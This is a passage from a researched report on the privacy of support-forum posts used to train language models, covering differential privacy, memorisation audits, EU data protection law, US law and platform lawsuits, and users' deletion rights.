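The developer also has to track the total privacy loss over training, because each step reveals a little more about the data. Adding up the ε of every step would greatly overstate the total, so developers use accounting software that calculates a tighter bound. Drawing batches at random lowers this bound, since most steps don't use Ruth's post.

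Clipping matters most for unusual posts, which tend to produce long gradients because the model predicts them badly. After clipping, one post can shift the average by at most *C*/*B*. In the best-known model trained this way, σ was about 0.61, so the typical noise in any one direction was 0.61*C*/*B*, more than half of a single post's maximum contribution. But if 1,000 posts in a batch pull in the same direction, their combined effect can be over 1,600 times the noise. A model can therefore learn how new mothers describe intrusive thoughts while learning very little about a particular mother who works at a dental surgery in Aldermouth.

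The method requires a lot of computation. It computes a separate gradient for each example, which is much slower than computing one for the whole batch, as ordinary training software does. Developers also need very large batches to keep the noise from obscuring what they want the model to learn.

### One post or forty

The definition doesn't specify what counts as a record. A developer can choose a passage, a document or everything one person wrote, and this choice is called the unit of privacy. Two developers who choose different units can both advertise an ε of 2 but give Ruth very different protection.

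Suppose a developer counts each post as one record and trains with an ε of 2. Removing one post can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 7.4, and removing a second can change it by up to another factor of 7.4. For someone with *k* posts, the simple bound is *k* × ε.

| Posts removed | Bound on ε | Largest change in any probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 times |
| 2 | 4 | 55 times |
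| 5 | 10 | 22,000 times |
| 40 | 40 × 2 = 80 | 5.5 × 10³⁴ times |

A bound of 80 is almost meaningless. An answer with a one in a million chance of appearing without Ruth's posts could be certain to appear with them. The allowance δ grows as well, to

δ × (exp(*k*ε) − 1) / (exp(ε) − 1)

Even if δ starts at about one in ten billion, this exceeds 1 by the thirteenth post, and from then on the formula guarantees nothing. Chua and colleagues note that tighter bounds exist for DP-SGD, so 80 is an overestimate. Still, a guarantee for each post is much weaker for someone who posts often, and in a support community the frequent posters are often the people who have been ill longest.

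A model with a weak bound may not leak. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey led by Google researchers, that the bound is for the worst case, in which an attacker has every other record, enormous computing power and outside data to compare. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that DP-SGD even protects against someone who holds the model's parameters, whereas a deployed chatbot exposes only its answers. The colleague who asks a chatbot about Ruth's sister has none of these advantages.

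Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how far real leakage falls below the bound. They fine-tuned four small models on data that included 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between one and 50 times. Then they prompted the models with the text that preceded each detail and checked whether they reproduced the detail. After ordinary training, one model reproduced 47% of the details that occurred five times and 88% of those that occurred ten times. After private training with an ε of 5 for each copy, the four models reproduced none in 9,600 tests, although the simple bound for a detail repeated 50 times is an ε of 250. Clipping without noise delayed leaks in some models, but one of them still reproduced every detail that occurred 50 times.

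Only 960 of the 9,600 tests involved details repeated 50 times. Even if those tests were independent, they could easily have missed a true leak rate of up to about 0.3%. Some of the protection may also come from the private models having learned less of everything. One model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47%, when guessing would score about 33%. The word "bipolar" is also enough to expose Ruth's sister, whereas an attacker needs every digit of a phone number.

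An experiment with invented facts comes closer to her case. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on facts such as the capital of a made-up place. With an ε of 13 or less, the model failed to learn facts that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. The test used only five facts at each level of repetition, and results from a small, old model can't show what a larger one would learn. But they suggest that a model might learn little from 40 mentions of a diagnosis, even where the formal guarantee no longer offers meaningful protection.

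### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that was then the largest open model trained from scratch in this way. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as its earlier model Gemma 2. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, a strict guarantee for a language model.

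The unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. To fill these sequences, the team joined short documents and split long ones. If Ruth's forum was in the data, one of her 300-token posts would probably have shared a sequence with unrelated text or been split across two. Her 40 posts could then count as 40 records or more. The team also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted every copy as a separate record. For a post sampled seven times, the simple bound is 14, which would allow an answer to become 1.2 million times as likely. The team sampled documents from most sources fewer than three times.

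In the blog post that announced the model, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally give a fact if many sequences contain information about it. They add that protecting each user would be better where developers can tell which text belongs to whom. Developers can seldom tell this from a web crawl.

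To test for copying, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared the next 50 it produced with the original. They found no copies, even when they allowed for differences of up to 10%. Every other Gemma model they tested had memorized a detectable amount. This is strong evidence against verbatim copying, but the test could not detect a fact that the model had learned but expressed in different words.

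VaultGemma performs much worse than ordinary models of its size. It correctly answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B and 6% for GPT-2. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 39%, compared with 61% for Gemma 3 1B and 48% for GPT-2. Google describes it as roughly equal to ordinary models from five years earlier, but that overstates its performance on HellaSwag, where it scored below GPT-2. Differences in the training data and methods may explain part of the gap with Gemma 3.

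Ramesh and colleagues compared VaultGemma with a closer match, a version of Gemma 2 trained on the same mixture of data but with twice as many parameters. They asked the models to write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim against Wikipedia. On scientific subjects, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% of Gemma 2's. VaultGemma did no better than the largest GPT-2, which was released in 2019, before any of those Wikipedia articles existed.

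The private model made false claims about what it had failed to learn instead of leaving it out. Ramesh and colleagues found a possible reason in other privately trained models, where the noise spread probability over more candidate words, including wrong ones. This is a safety problem for a support chatbot, because a new mother who asks whether she can take a drug while breastfeeding may be better off with no answer than with an invented one.

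### Protecting everything one person wrote

A developer can give Ruth a meaningful guarantee by treating all 40 of her posts as one record. Chua and colleagues describe a version of DP-SGD that picks a random batch of users, takes some posts from each and averages each user's gradients before clipping. The combined effect of Ruth's posts on the model then has the same limit as that of a single post by another user, and an ε of 2 covers her whole history. A second method limits each user to a fixed number of posts and adds enough noise to hide that many.

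They tested both methods on emails from Enron, using GPT-2 and counting each sender as one record. The median sender had two emails in the data, but one had 5,049, so a guarantee for each email would have protected people very unequally. With at most ten emails from each sender, the second method gave these perplexities, where lower is better:

| Privacy setting | Enron emails, one record per sender | Book summaries, one record per book |
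|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 25.6 |
| ε = 8 | 28.5 | 27.0 |
| ε = 1 | 35.2 | 27.3 |

The first method produced broadly similar results on the emails. Protecting everything a person wrote therefore made the model perform much worse on the emails but only slightly worse on the book summaries. Support posts are more like the emails, since many different people write them about their own lives, but this table does not show how much performance a model trained on a forum would lose.

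The number and choice of posts per person also affect how well the model works. With an ε of 1, allowing five emails per sender worked better than allowing two or ten, because extra emails give the model more to learn from but require more noise. Picking each sender's longest emails worked slightly better than picking at random. On a support forum, that rule would select each person's longest and probably most revealing posts, so a developer might reasonably select posts another way and accept a slightly worse model.

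Whoever trains the model must know which posts belong to the same person. The company that hosts Ruth's forum can group posts by username and then delete the usernames before training, but a developer who receives posts with the usernames already removed can't group them. Even with usernames, someone who opens a throwaway account for her worst confession counts as two users. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that this weakens her guarantee but doesn't remove it, since an ε of 1 for each account becomes 2 for the person.

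Size is a harder obstacle, because private fine-tuning of a language model typically needs at least tens of thousands of records, according to Ponomareva and colleagues. A forum with 3,000 members and 60,000 posts would have enough records if each post counted as one, but far too few if each member did. The model's developer would be tempted to count posts, which would make training possible but give the most active members the least protection.

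### Private fine-tuning and synthetic posts

Most developers who want to use support posts would fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for a particular purpose, rather than train one from scratch. They could do the fine-tuning with differential privacy. Memorization is worst in fine-tuning because the datasets are small and the model is often trained on them several times. Du and colleagues report that, for the same reasons, membership inference works much better on fine-tuning data than on text from a model's main training.

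Private fine-tuning protects data only during that final stage of training. Suppose a company privately fine-tunes an open model on Ruth's forum, but the model had already been trained on a web crawl that included the forum. The company could truthfully report a small ε for its own training, even though the finished model still contained whatever it had memorized earlier. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that such a model can create a false sense of security. Before relying on the guarantee, the company would need to know what the original model was trained on, and most developers don't publish that.

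Private fine-tuning can also limit how much new information a model learns. Ramesh and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI subjects that were mostly too new for the model to know about. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the claims it wrote about those AI subjects were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, but private fine-tuning reached only 33.8% with an ε of 16 and 31.6% with an ε of 8. Human reviewers also found that the private model's claims had less support in the articles, though they often disagreed with the software's judgments of individual claims.

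An ε of 16 is a weak guarantee, since it allows a single passage to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of nearly nine million. But a developer may not need support posts for rare facts, since information about drugs could come from medical sources. The posts may be most useful for what thousands of members have in common, such as how people describe shame or which replies calm them down, and private training preserves common patterns best. It is reasonable to hope that this approach would work, but none of these experiments used support posts.

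A developer can also use the real posts only to produce artificial ones. The developer fine-tunes a model on the forum with differential privacy and has it write new posts, an approach that Ponomareva and colleagues recommend when there is enough data. Anything made from the model's output keeps the original guarantee, so researchers can share the artificial posts, read them and train any number of models on them in the ordinary way. Artificial posts made without differential privacy don't have this guarantee, because the model may copy real ones.

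For a smaller forum, a developer could try private evolution, which needs no training on the posts. An existing model writes many candidate posts. A program matches each real post to the candidates most similar to it, counts the matches for each candidate, and adds noise to the totals so that no single post decides the result. The model then writes variations on the candidates with the highest totals, and the process repeats. In their comparison of methods for images, Ponomareva and colleagues prefer private evolution for collections of under 5,000 items. It works less well when the real data is unlike anything the existing model has learned.

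Artificial posts are likely to underrepresent unusual experiences. If only one member of Ruth's forum describes a rare reaction to a drug, a good private method has to hide her account, even though it may be the most useful thing on the forum for the next woman who has the same reaction. A developer can't fix this by improving the method, because the guarantee requires hiding what only one person contributed.

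Ponomareva and colleagues also recommend attacking the trained model before anyone uses it, including with attacks that go beyond the chosen unit of privacy. For a forum, a developer could add 100 invented members with 40 posts each, repeat one invented secret throughout each member's posts, and count how many secrets the model reproduces. The test should try to recover the secrets directly, because Noor and colleagues found that a membership inference score was barely better than chance at predicting which details a model would reproduce.

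### Whether the guarantee covers Ruth's sister

Protecting all of Ruth's posts as one record also protects her sister, Jo, if only Ruth has written about Jo. A model trained with Ruth's posts must then behave much like one trained without any mention of Jo's diagnosis. Protecting each post separately would not ensure this, because Ruth mentions the diagnosis in several posts.

Brown and colleagues' main objection to differential privacy for language applies when other people write about Jo too. The method assumes that developers can divide data so that each person's secrets stay in a separate record, but people share information, so one secret can appear in several people's writing. Another member may quote Ruth's account of the diagnosis, Ruth's husband may describe it on a forum for fathers, and Jo may post about it herself. Removing everything Ruth wrote would leave all three in the data.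 A developer could count a whole thread as one record, but this would include the replies and not the posts by Ruth's husband or Jo.

If the diagnosis appears in text by five people and each person has an ε of 2, the bound for the five together is 10, and the largest possible factor is 22,000. Differential privacy therefore gives very little formal protection to a secret shared within a whole support community, though Brown and colleagues consider such a secret just as private as one that few people know. They would prefer a guarantee for each secret, under which adding or removing every mention of Jo's diagnosis would barely change the model. But a developer would first have to find every mention, and differential privacy is attractive largely because developers don't have to do that.

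Ganesh and colleagues offer a partial solution. In their example, Alice emails Bob to say she hopes he is recovering well from surgery. If the email counts only as Alice's, a guarantee for Bob's data does not cover it. So they link each email to its sender and all its recipients, then keep a subset in which no one is linked to more than a set number of emails. They can then promise Bob that the model would be nearly the same if every email he had sent or received contained different text.

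This works for Bob because his address is on the email. Jo neither wrote nor received Ruth's posts, and many relatives on a support forum appear only as "my sister" or "my ex". To include them, a developer would have to work out which posts describe the same person and keep a list of who is ill, who drinks and who hit whom. That list would be more dangerous than most of what a model is likely to leak. It would also miss people, and Jo could not check whether she was on it.

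Ponomareva and colleagues accept that people share secrets across records and that a guarantee for each secret is currently unrealistic, but they argue that the protection weakens gradually. When several relatives discuss one person's illness, the bound is looser than for a single writer, but it still exists. A developer who expects up to five people to mention the same secret could train with an ε of 0.4 for each person, which keeps the bound for all five at 2. This would add noise and make the model worse.

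Brown and colleagues concede that true leakage is often well below the bound, and that training a model with differential privacy is better than training the same model without it. They object to presenting the method as a promise that people's secrets are safe. If the developer was going to train on the forum anyway, private training can only reduce Jo's risk. But if the guarantee persuades the developer to use a forum it would have left alone, she takes on a small new risk because of a promise made to someone else.

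## Who may authorise the use: data protection law, platforms and the people who posted

Even if a model could never reveal anything about Ruth or Jo, its developer would still need a right to use the posts. In the EU, anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis, plus a separate exception if the data concerns health. American law requires much less, and developers in the US have had more trouble with the websites they copied than with the people who posted on them.

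### Legitimate interests instead of consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, can apply to Ruth's posts even though she never gives her name. It covers anyone whom others could identify indirectly, by any means they are reasonably likely to use, and a town, a job and a new baby could be enough to identify her.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted its draft guidelines on scraping on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. In mid-November its website still had only the first version, so the final text may differ.

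The board explains that consent seldom works because a company that scrapes the web has no relationship with the people whose data it collects and usually can't find them all to ask. Posting something on a public page doesn't count as consent to scraping for a particular purpose. Neither does a site's failure to block crawlers, even if it has no robots.txt, the file that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone.

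Developers therefore mostly rely on legitimate interests, which requires them to show that they have a lawful, clearly stated interest, that they need the personal data to pursue it, and that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The board accepts that building a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest. Need is harder to show for support forum data, because a developer has to consider whether a less intrusive option, such as narrower collection or artificial data, would work equally well. Kim and colleagues' experiment didn't establish that a model needs real support posts to respond well to people in distress.

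When developers weigh competing interests, the board wants them to give people's interests more weight the more private the data is. It counts loss of control over one's own words as a harm, along with self-censorship, which it thinks could result if people who meant to write anonymously realise that a model with web search might identify them. One precaution it suggests is excluding material that could expose people to abuse, prejudice or physical violence. That would cover a forum for women leaving violent partners, regardless of what the law says about health.

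Precautions can tip the balance in a developer's favour only if they go beyond what the law already requires. In the board's first example, a company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, and does nothing to protect the recordings or prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interests. In its second, a company that builds a text model will generally pass the balancing test if it uses only freely accessible text that people have clearly made public themselves, limits memorization, lists its sources and helps people exercise their rights. Passing this test is not enough for health data, even if a developer could fit Ruth's forum into the second example.

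### What members could have expected

The balance also depends on what people could reasonably expect. The board thinks people may know by now that others collect what they publish online, but it doesn't think they always expect this from every company and for every purpose. It uses two content-sharing platforms to illustrate the limits of what people expect.

| | Scraping is foreseeable | Scraping is not foreseeable |
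|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone can read the platform | Robots.txt and CAPTCHA tests keep crawlers out |
| Rules | No ban on scraping | The platform states that nobody may use members' data to develop AI |
| What the platform tells members | Others may scrape their content | It does not allow that use |

Ruth's forum matches neither column. Its pages are open and its administrators haven't blocked crawlers, but they have never mentioned scraping to members. The board's rule of thumb is that people are more likely to expect others to use information they have made public themselves. It also tells developers to consider what kind of site they are copying and who posts there. This helps Ruth, because a new mother on a depression forum has less reason than someone posting holiday photographs to expect an AI company to copy her posts. The rule of thumb doesn't apply to Jo, who made nothing visible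 to anyone.

The administrators can change this. If they block AI crawlers and say on the site that they don't allow training, the forum moves into the right-hand column. The board also separately tells developers to leave out sites that clearly object. If the administrators warn members that scraping may happen, the forum moves towards the left. A warning from an administrator who can't stop the crawlers could therefore weaken the members' legal position. The board partly guards against this by noting that telling people about a use does not by itself make it one they could reasonably expect.

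Developers also have to tell people what they are doing. For a collection of 20 years of forum posts without direct identifiers, the board accepts a public notice, together with other precautions, because nobody can write to everyone in the collection. But it says that a company should inform each person if it fine-tunes a model on two years of discussion by a closed group of 5,000 people whose names and email addresses it has.

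A company that fine-tuned a model on Ruth's forum would fall between these examples, because the group is small but its members use pseudonyms. The company could still ask the administrators to post an announcement or send members a message. A notice on its own website seems a poor substitute, since Tran and colleagues' participants objected strongly to not being told, and Ruth would have to know the company existed before she could look for the notice.

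### Whether a health forum's data can be incidental

The GDPR prohibits processing special category data, which includes information about health, sex life and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. Under EU law, a team that deliberately collected posts from r/SuicideWatch, as Kim and colleagues did, would have to rely on an exception such as explicit consent or scientific research.

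Developers who crawl the whole web can't avoid picking up some health data. The board suggests that they may be able to borrow an argument from *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about search engines. The court held that the prohibition applies to search engines, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The operator has to act when someone asks it to review the results for her name, but doesn't have to examine every page before listing it.

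The board thinks similar reasoning could apply to AI training if a developer meets four conditions:

1. Its activity resembles a search engine's in the relevant respects.
2. It processes special category data only incidentally and residually, and never on purpose.
3. It would find it difficult or impossible to assess whether the material contains such data, and how much, and therefore to avoid collecting it.
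4. It takes the measures within its power to stop such data from spreading.

A footnote defines incidental and residual collection as processing that the developer does not intend, but that happens to some extent despite measures to prevent it. A remark about chemotherapy on a gardening forum fits this definition well, because a developer using reasonable filters would not expect to find it there.

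Ruth's forum is different because its name and home page make its subject clear. A developer may be able to show that it did not intend to collect the forum, by arguing that the crawl took in billions of pages and nobody at the company chose this one. But the definition also requires measures to prevent the collection, and a developer who never tried to exclude health forums took none. It would also be hard to argue that nobody could have known what the forum contained, because software like Wettig and colleagues' can find many health forums without anyone reading them.

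Collection from a health forum can therefore be incidental only if the developer tried to avoid it. If the developer excluded known health forums, filtered the rest by topic, and still collected Ruth's forum because the software misclassified it as a general parenting site, her posts could count as residual. On this reading, the exception is narrow for forums devoted to an illness and much wider for places like r/relationships, where depression and addiction come up constantly but are not the stated subject. Much of the most intimate text that developers use comes from such communities.

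The comparison with search engines may not hold up either. A search engine that accepts a removal request can stop showing the result, but the board admits that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. The board also describes the ruling as relevant only to similar activities in similar circumstances, not as a general exemption. If a court decided that training a model was too unlike running a search engine, developers would lose this argument for the gardening forum as well.

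A developer who satisfies the first three conditions must still take measures at every stage of the model's life. Earlier evidence about deduplication, filters and unlearning suggests that some of these measures would be difficult.

| Stage | What the draft asks for | Difficulty with support posts |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Precise criteria, filters, and exclusion of some types of site that by their structure contain such data | Many support communities share a website with unrelated ones |
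| After collection | Deletion at once or as soon as the developer identifies the data, including after a plausible request | Software has to recognise a disclosure that may name no illness |
| During development | Tests against the best known attacks, and filters on the model's output | A filter often can't tell whether a sentence describes a real person |
| After release | Constant monitoring, and prompt action when special category data appears | The company may not recognise a true fact about a stranger |

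France's regulator, CNIL, is more specific about sites like Ruth's, since its default exclusion list would include health forums, according to the Hogan Lovells summary discussed earlier. The EDPB's draft also recommends leaving out sites whose subject makes them particularly intrusive, but its example is a type of site used mainly by minors. A developer who follows only the draft therefore has to work out that the same reasoning applies to Ruth's forum. CNIL has called for a law specifically on scraping and says its guidance applies in the absence of one.

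### Whether Ruth made her illness public

A developer might avoid the argument about incidental collection by relying on another GDPR exception, for data that the person concerned has "manifestly made public". Ruth wrote on an open page and knew that strangers would read it.

In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice read this exception strictly. It held that someone who enters information on a website or app manifestly makes it public only if she has explicitly chosen beforehand, with full knowledge of the facts, to make it accessible to an unlimited number of people. If a forum asked each member whether search engines and strangers should see her posts, her agreeing would be good evidence of such a choice. Ruth's forum shows every post to everyone without asking. Her decision to post there might count as the choice, particularly if the registration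 page explained who could read the forum, but the developer would have to show that she understood this.

Ruth's pseudonym also makes it unclear whether the exception applies. The developer could argue that she published the fact of her depression, whatever name appeared above it. Ruth could answer that she published it about a username and took care not to publish it about herself. Both descriptions are accurate. But if the exception covers the post only while nobody can connect it with Ruth, it stops protecting the developer once the connection could hurt her. The 2023 case concerned tracking by a social network, so it does not settle the point.

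The exception doesn't cover Jo's diagnosis, because only Jo could have made it public and she did not. A developer who relied on it would have to remove everything members wrote about their relatives' health. Because many disclosures in support communities concern other people, the exception can't justify using a whole forum, even if every member had knowingly published her own story.

### The Digital Omnibus

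The EU may soon change these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes the two most relevant changes. The package would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to build and run AI systems, and it would add an exception for special category data that ends up in training sets.

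National governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, narrowed the exception. A Council note proposed limiting it to the "incidental and residual" processing of sensitive data, the same words that the EDPB uses. A draft from May 2026 excluded the prompts people type into chatbots, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. If erasing the data would take disproportionate effort, such as rebuilding the model, the draft allowed the developer to leave the data in place but required the developer to protect it from further use.

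After a deadlock in June (Il Sole 24 Ore, *EU regulations*), the Council announced an agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The position isn't law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and must then agree on a final text with the Council and the Commission.

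Under the Council's version, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*, developers could not collect health data on purpose. They would have to delete any they found or, where that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This would put developers in a stronger legal position than arguing by analogy with search engines. It would not make Ruth's forum easier to use for training, because a developer would still have to explain how health data from a postnatal depression forum had been collected incidentally.

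The Council's wording on legitimate interests has caused more alarm. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would automatically override people's rights whenever the companies processed data in the context of AI. The campaign group adds that the safeguards the Council mentions, including the right to object, already apply under existing law. Cornelißen thinks developers would still have to weigh their interests against people's, because the legal basis the wording refers to includes that test. If Cornelißen is right, the change mostly confirms what developers already do. If noyb is right, it would remove the step at which a regulator can now decide that a support forum is too sensitive to use. Courts might have to choose between the two readings if the wording survives.

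Another amendment could matter more for forums that sell their archives. Under the Council's text, pseudonymised data would not count as personal data in the hands of a company that cannot identify the people behind it. If Ruth's host removed the usernames and sold the posts to a developer that couldn't identify anyone, the GDPR would not restrict the developer's use of them. But Lermen and colleagues' experiments make it hard to claim that a developer couldn't identify a member with 40 detailed posts. Cornelißen points out that the data becomes personal again when a company passes it to someone who can identify the person. That might happen if a chatbot repeated Ruth's paragraph to Jo's colleague, although the governments were probably thinking of companies that trade datasets.

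### American law

American privacy law gives people who post in public much less protection. HIPAA, as noted earlier, would not normally apply. The California Consumer Privacy Act, one of the stricter state laws, exempts information that a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the general public. Ruth's posts would probably be exempt.

California's exemption even covers facts that a person disclosed to someone who then made them available, provided the person hadn't restricted them to a specific audience. If Jo told Ruth about her own diagnosis without asking her to keep it in the family, a company could argue that Ruth's post was public information about Jo. Under the GDPR, the same information is still Jo's health data, and Ruth can't waive Jo's protection.

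The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against companies that mislead their users. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage app, delete facial recognition models built with users' photographs. A similar order might follow if a forum host promised confidentiality and then sold the posts. But a developer who scrapes the forum has usually made no promises to its members that it could break.

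### Permission from the platform

American disputes about forum text have instead mostly been between companies. According to Fortune (2025), Reddit says its licences with Google, OpenAI and others let it protect users, including their right to delete what they wrote. When a user deletes a post or comment, Reddit's Compliance API notifies licensees so that they can remove it from their systems too.

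Reddit sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in June 2025, accusing it of ignoring Reddit's user agreement and getting round technical barriers to copy posts for training. Reddit also alleges that Anthropic never connected to the Compliance API, and so would not have learned which posts users had deleted (The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude*). Reddit says Anthropic's bots visited the site over 100,000 times after Anthropic had said it was blocking them (MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot* quotes the complaint). Anthropic disputes Reddit's claims.

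If the allegation about the tool is true, Anthropic had no automatic way of being notified of deletions from Reddit. That doesn't show how many deleted posts the company kept or whether a model memorized any of them. NDTV's *Reddit Sues AI Startup Anthropic For 'Stealing' Data* reports that the complaint also quotes Claude as saying that it was trained on some Reddit data and did not know whether that content had been deleted. A chatbot's account of its own training is weak evidence, because the model generates a plausible answer without access to the company's records.

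So far the courts have decided mainly where to hear the case. Anthropic moved it to federal court, arguing that Reddit's complaint was really about copying, which falls under federal copyright law. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed in March 2026 and sent it back to the state court in San Francisco. Rijo lists Reddit's five claims as breach of contract, unjust enrichment, interference with its servers, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition. The order states, for example, that Anthropic is bound by the user agreement, but Rijo explains that such statements rest on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits.

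The claim about contracts with users comes closest to the interests of someone like Ruth. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc v Anthropic PBC* (2026), Reddit argued that it has a duty to protect its users' privacy and that Anthropic bypassed measures designed to do so. The judge accepted that this made the claim different from a copyright claim. A platform's promise to its members can therefore help the platform in court against a company that copies their posts.

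The members are not parties to the lawsuit, however. Reddit is seeking damages, Anthropic's profits from the posts and an order restricting their use, according to PPC Land's *Reddit files lawsuit against Anthropic over unauthorized Claude AI training*. A woman who wrote about her overdose on r/depression would receive none of the money. An order might help her. By Reddit's account of what licences do, a settlement in which Anthropic bought one would help her too, but the company would go on using her post until she deleted it.

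Reddit's users hold the copyright in the posts that Reddit licenses. Masnick and Cushing point this out in *reddit*, a collection of articles on the news site Techdirt, when discussing Reddit's separate suit against Perplexity, SerpApi and others. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) says that its ban on taking posts applies however Perplexity obtained them, and that Perplexity's citations to Reddit rose fortyfold after Reddit told it to stop. A member could in principle bring her own copyright claim, but in the United States she would normally have to register her posts first and sue under her real name, giving up the anonymity she was trying to protect.

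A licence from a platform also does not settle the questions of EU law. The EDPB holds that a developer training on a dataset scraped by another company is, in principle, responsible for its own processing, and the same reasoning should apply to a dataset bought from a forum. The contract gives the developer access to the posts but cannot supply the members' consent. If the forum told members about the deal before they posted, that might affect how they could expect their posts to be used.

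Hosts therefore have more power to refuse on their members' behalf than to agree for them. An administrator who blocks crawlers and bans AI training protects everybody on the forum, including Jo. An administrator who wants to allow training has the members' email addresses and, unlike a scraper, can ask each of them. One forum in Lobban and colleagues' study similarly asked its new users about research.

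### Crisis Text Line

A formal agreement can count for little, as the American charity Crisis Text Line learned. The helpline, whose data sharing Brown and colleagues criticise, helped create Loris.ai, a company that sells software for handling difficult customer service conversations, and kept a stake in it. Crisis Text Line shared conversation data with Loris after removing names and other identifying details.

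The helpline sent people who contacted it a link to its terms of service, which disclosed that it might share data. They agreed to the terms by continuing to text. Few people who are thinking about suicide will stop to read terms of service, and those who did would have had to accept them or look for help elsewhere. South Korea's regulator took a similar view of the vague terms that Lee Luda's developer relied on.

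Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022. Within days the charity ended it and asked Loris to delete the data. The charity said it understood that people did not want it to share any data with the company, even with identifying details removed. Critics objected to the use itself, whether or not anyone had recognised a texter.

The case differs from Ruth's because the conversations were private, and the helpline had a more direct duty to the people who wrote to it than a web crawler's operator has to anyone. That duty is also why public criticism worked so quickly. A helpline can't do its job without people's trust, and this one knew which company held the data. When several developers have copied a forum, its members may not know whom to criticise, and the developers don't depend on their trust.

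### After Ruth deletes a post

Suppose Ruth recovers, goes back to work, and deletes everything she wrote. What she can still obtain depends on who has a copy.

| Who has it | What Ruth can get | What she can't get |
|---|---|---|
| The forum | Removal of her posts | Removal of every reply that quotes or describes them, without the administrators' help |
| A company with a licence that covers deletions | Removal from its stored data after the platform notifies it | Removal from models it has already trained |
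| A company that scraped the forum | In the EU, deletion of health data from its datasets if her request is plausible | Any response from companies she has never heard of |
| A public archive | Removal from the archive, if its operators agree or the law requires it | Removal from copies that other people have downloaded |
| The operator of a trained model | Output filters, and perhaps a later version trained without her posts | Reliable removal from the present model |

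The draft guidelines would help her with health data in particular. If her request plausibly indicated that a post falls under the GDPR's prohibition, the developer would have to delete it from the dataset, even without proof. A thread on a postnatal depression forum should easily meet that standard. The board also expects the developer to block the information when it appears in the trained model's output, and to consider unlearning if reliable methods become available.

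California's right to delete would probably not help Ruth against a scraper, even without the exemption for public information. The right applies to data that a business collected from the person, and the scraper collected hers from the forum.

To make a request in the EU, Ruth has to show which posts are hers. The EDPB notes that developers who don't need to identify people don't have to do so just to honour certain rights, including access and erasure, unless those people supply the identifying information themselves. It also suggests opt-out lists that people could join before any scraping. These would stop a model from learning the posts, but members would still have to give details that identify them on each site, possibly to several companies.

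Jo has the same rights over her own health data but would find them even harder to use, because she doesn't know that Ruth's posts exist. If she found out, she would have to tell each company that she is the sister in the story, which would confirm the diagnosis and identify Ruth as the writer.

The forum's host could spare both of them some of this. It knows which posts a member has deleted, and it can pass on their web addresses or reference numbers without revealing who wrote them. Reddit has a tool that sends such notices automatically, but only to companies that have agreed to receive them. A small forum that has never licensed its posts has no list of companies to notify.

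## What leaving support communities out would cost, and whether it can be done

To leave support communities out, a developer must first find them among billions of unlabelled pages. The developer can use a list of sites and subreddits, run software that recognises disclosures, or rely on site owners to signal that they refuse AI training.

### Lists of sites and subreddits

Excluding communities by name works well on Reddit. Soldaini and colleagues already dropped 26,123 subreddits from Dolma this way, so adding r/depression and r/SuicideWatch to the list would have been trivial. If a developer published its list, members could easily check whether their own community was on it.

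Independent forums are harder to list. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) studied what a model would lose if every news publisher refused AI training. They found it difficult to get a full list of sites on one subject, so they used an existing list of 1,158 publishers. News publishers want to be found, but a postnatal depression forum run by two volunteers may not appear in any directory. With software like Wettig and colleagues', a developer could find sites where most pages are health-related forum discussions, then have someone check each site, which is much less work than checking each post.

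A list still misses disclosures in places with a broader purpose. For example, a woman may describe her husband's drinking on a general parenting site. A developer would need a classifier to remove her post without dropping the whole site.

### Classifiers and rare disclosures

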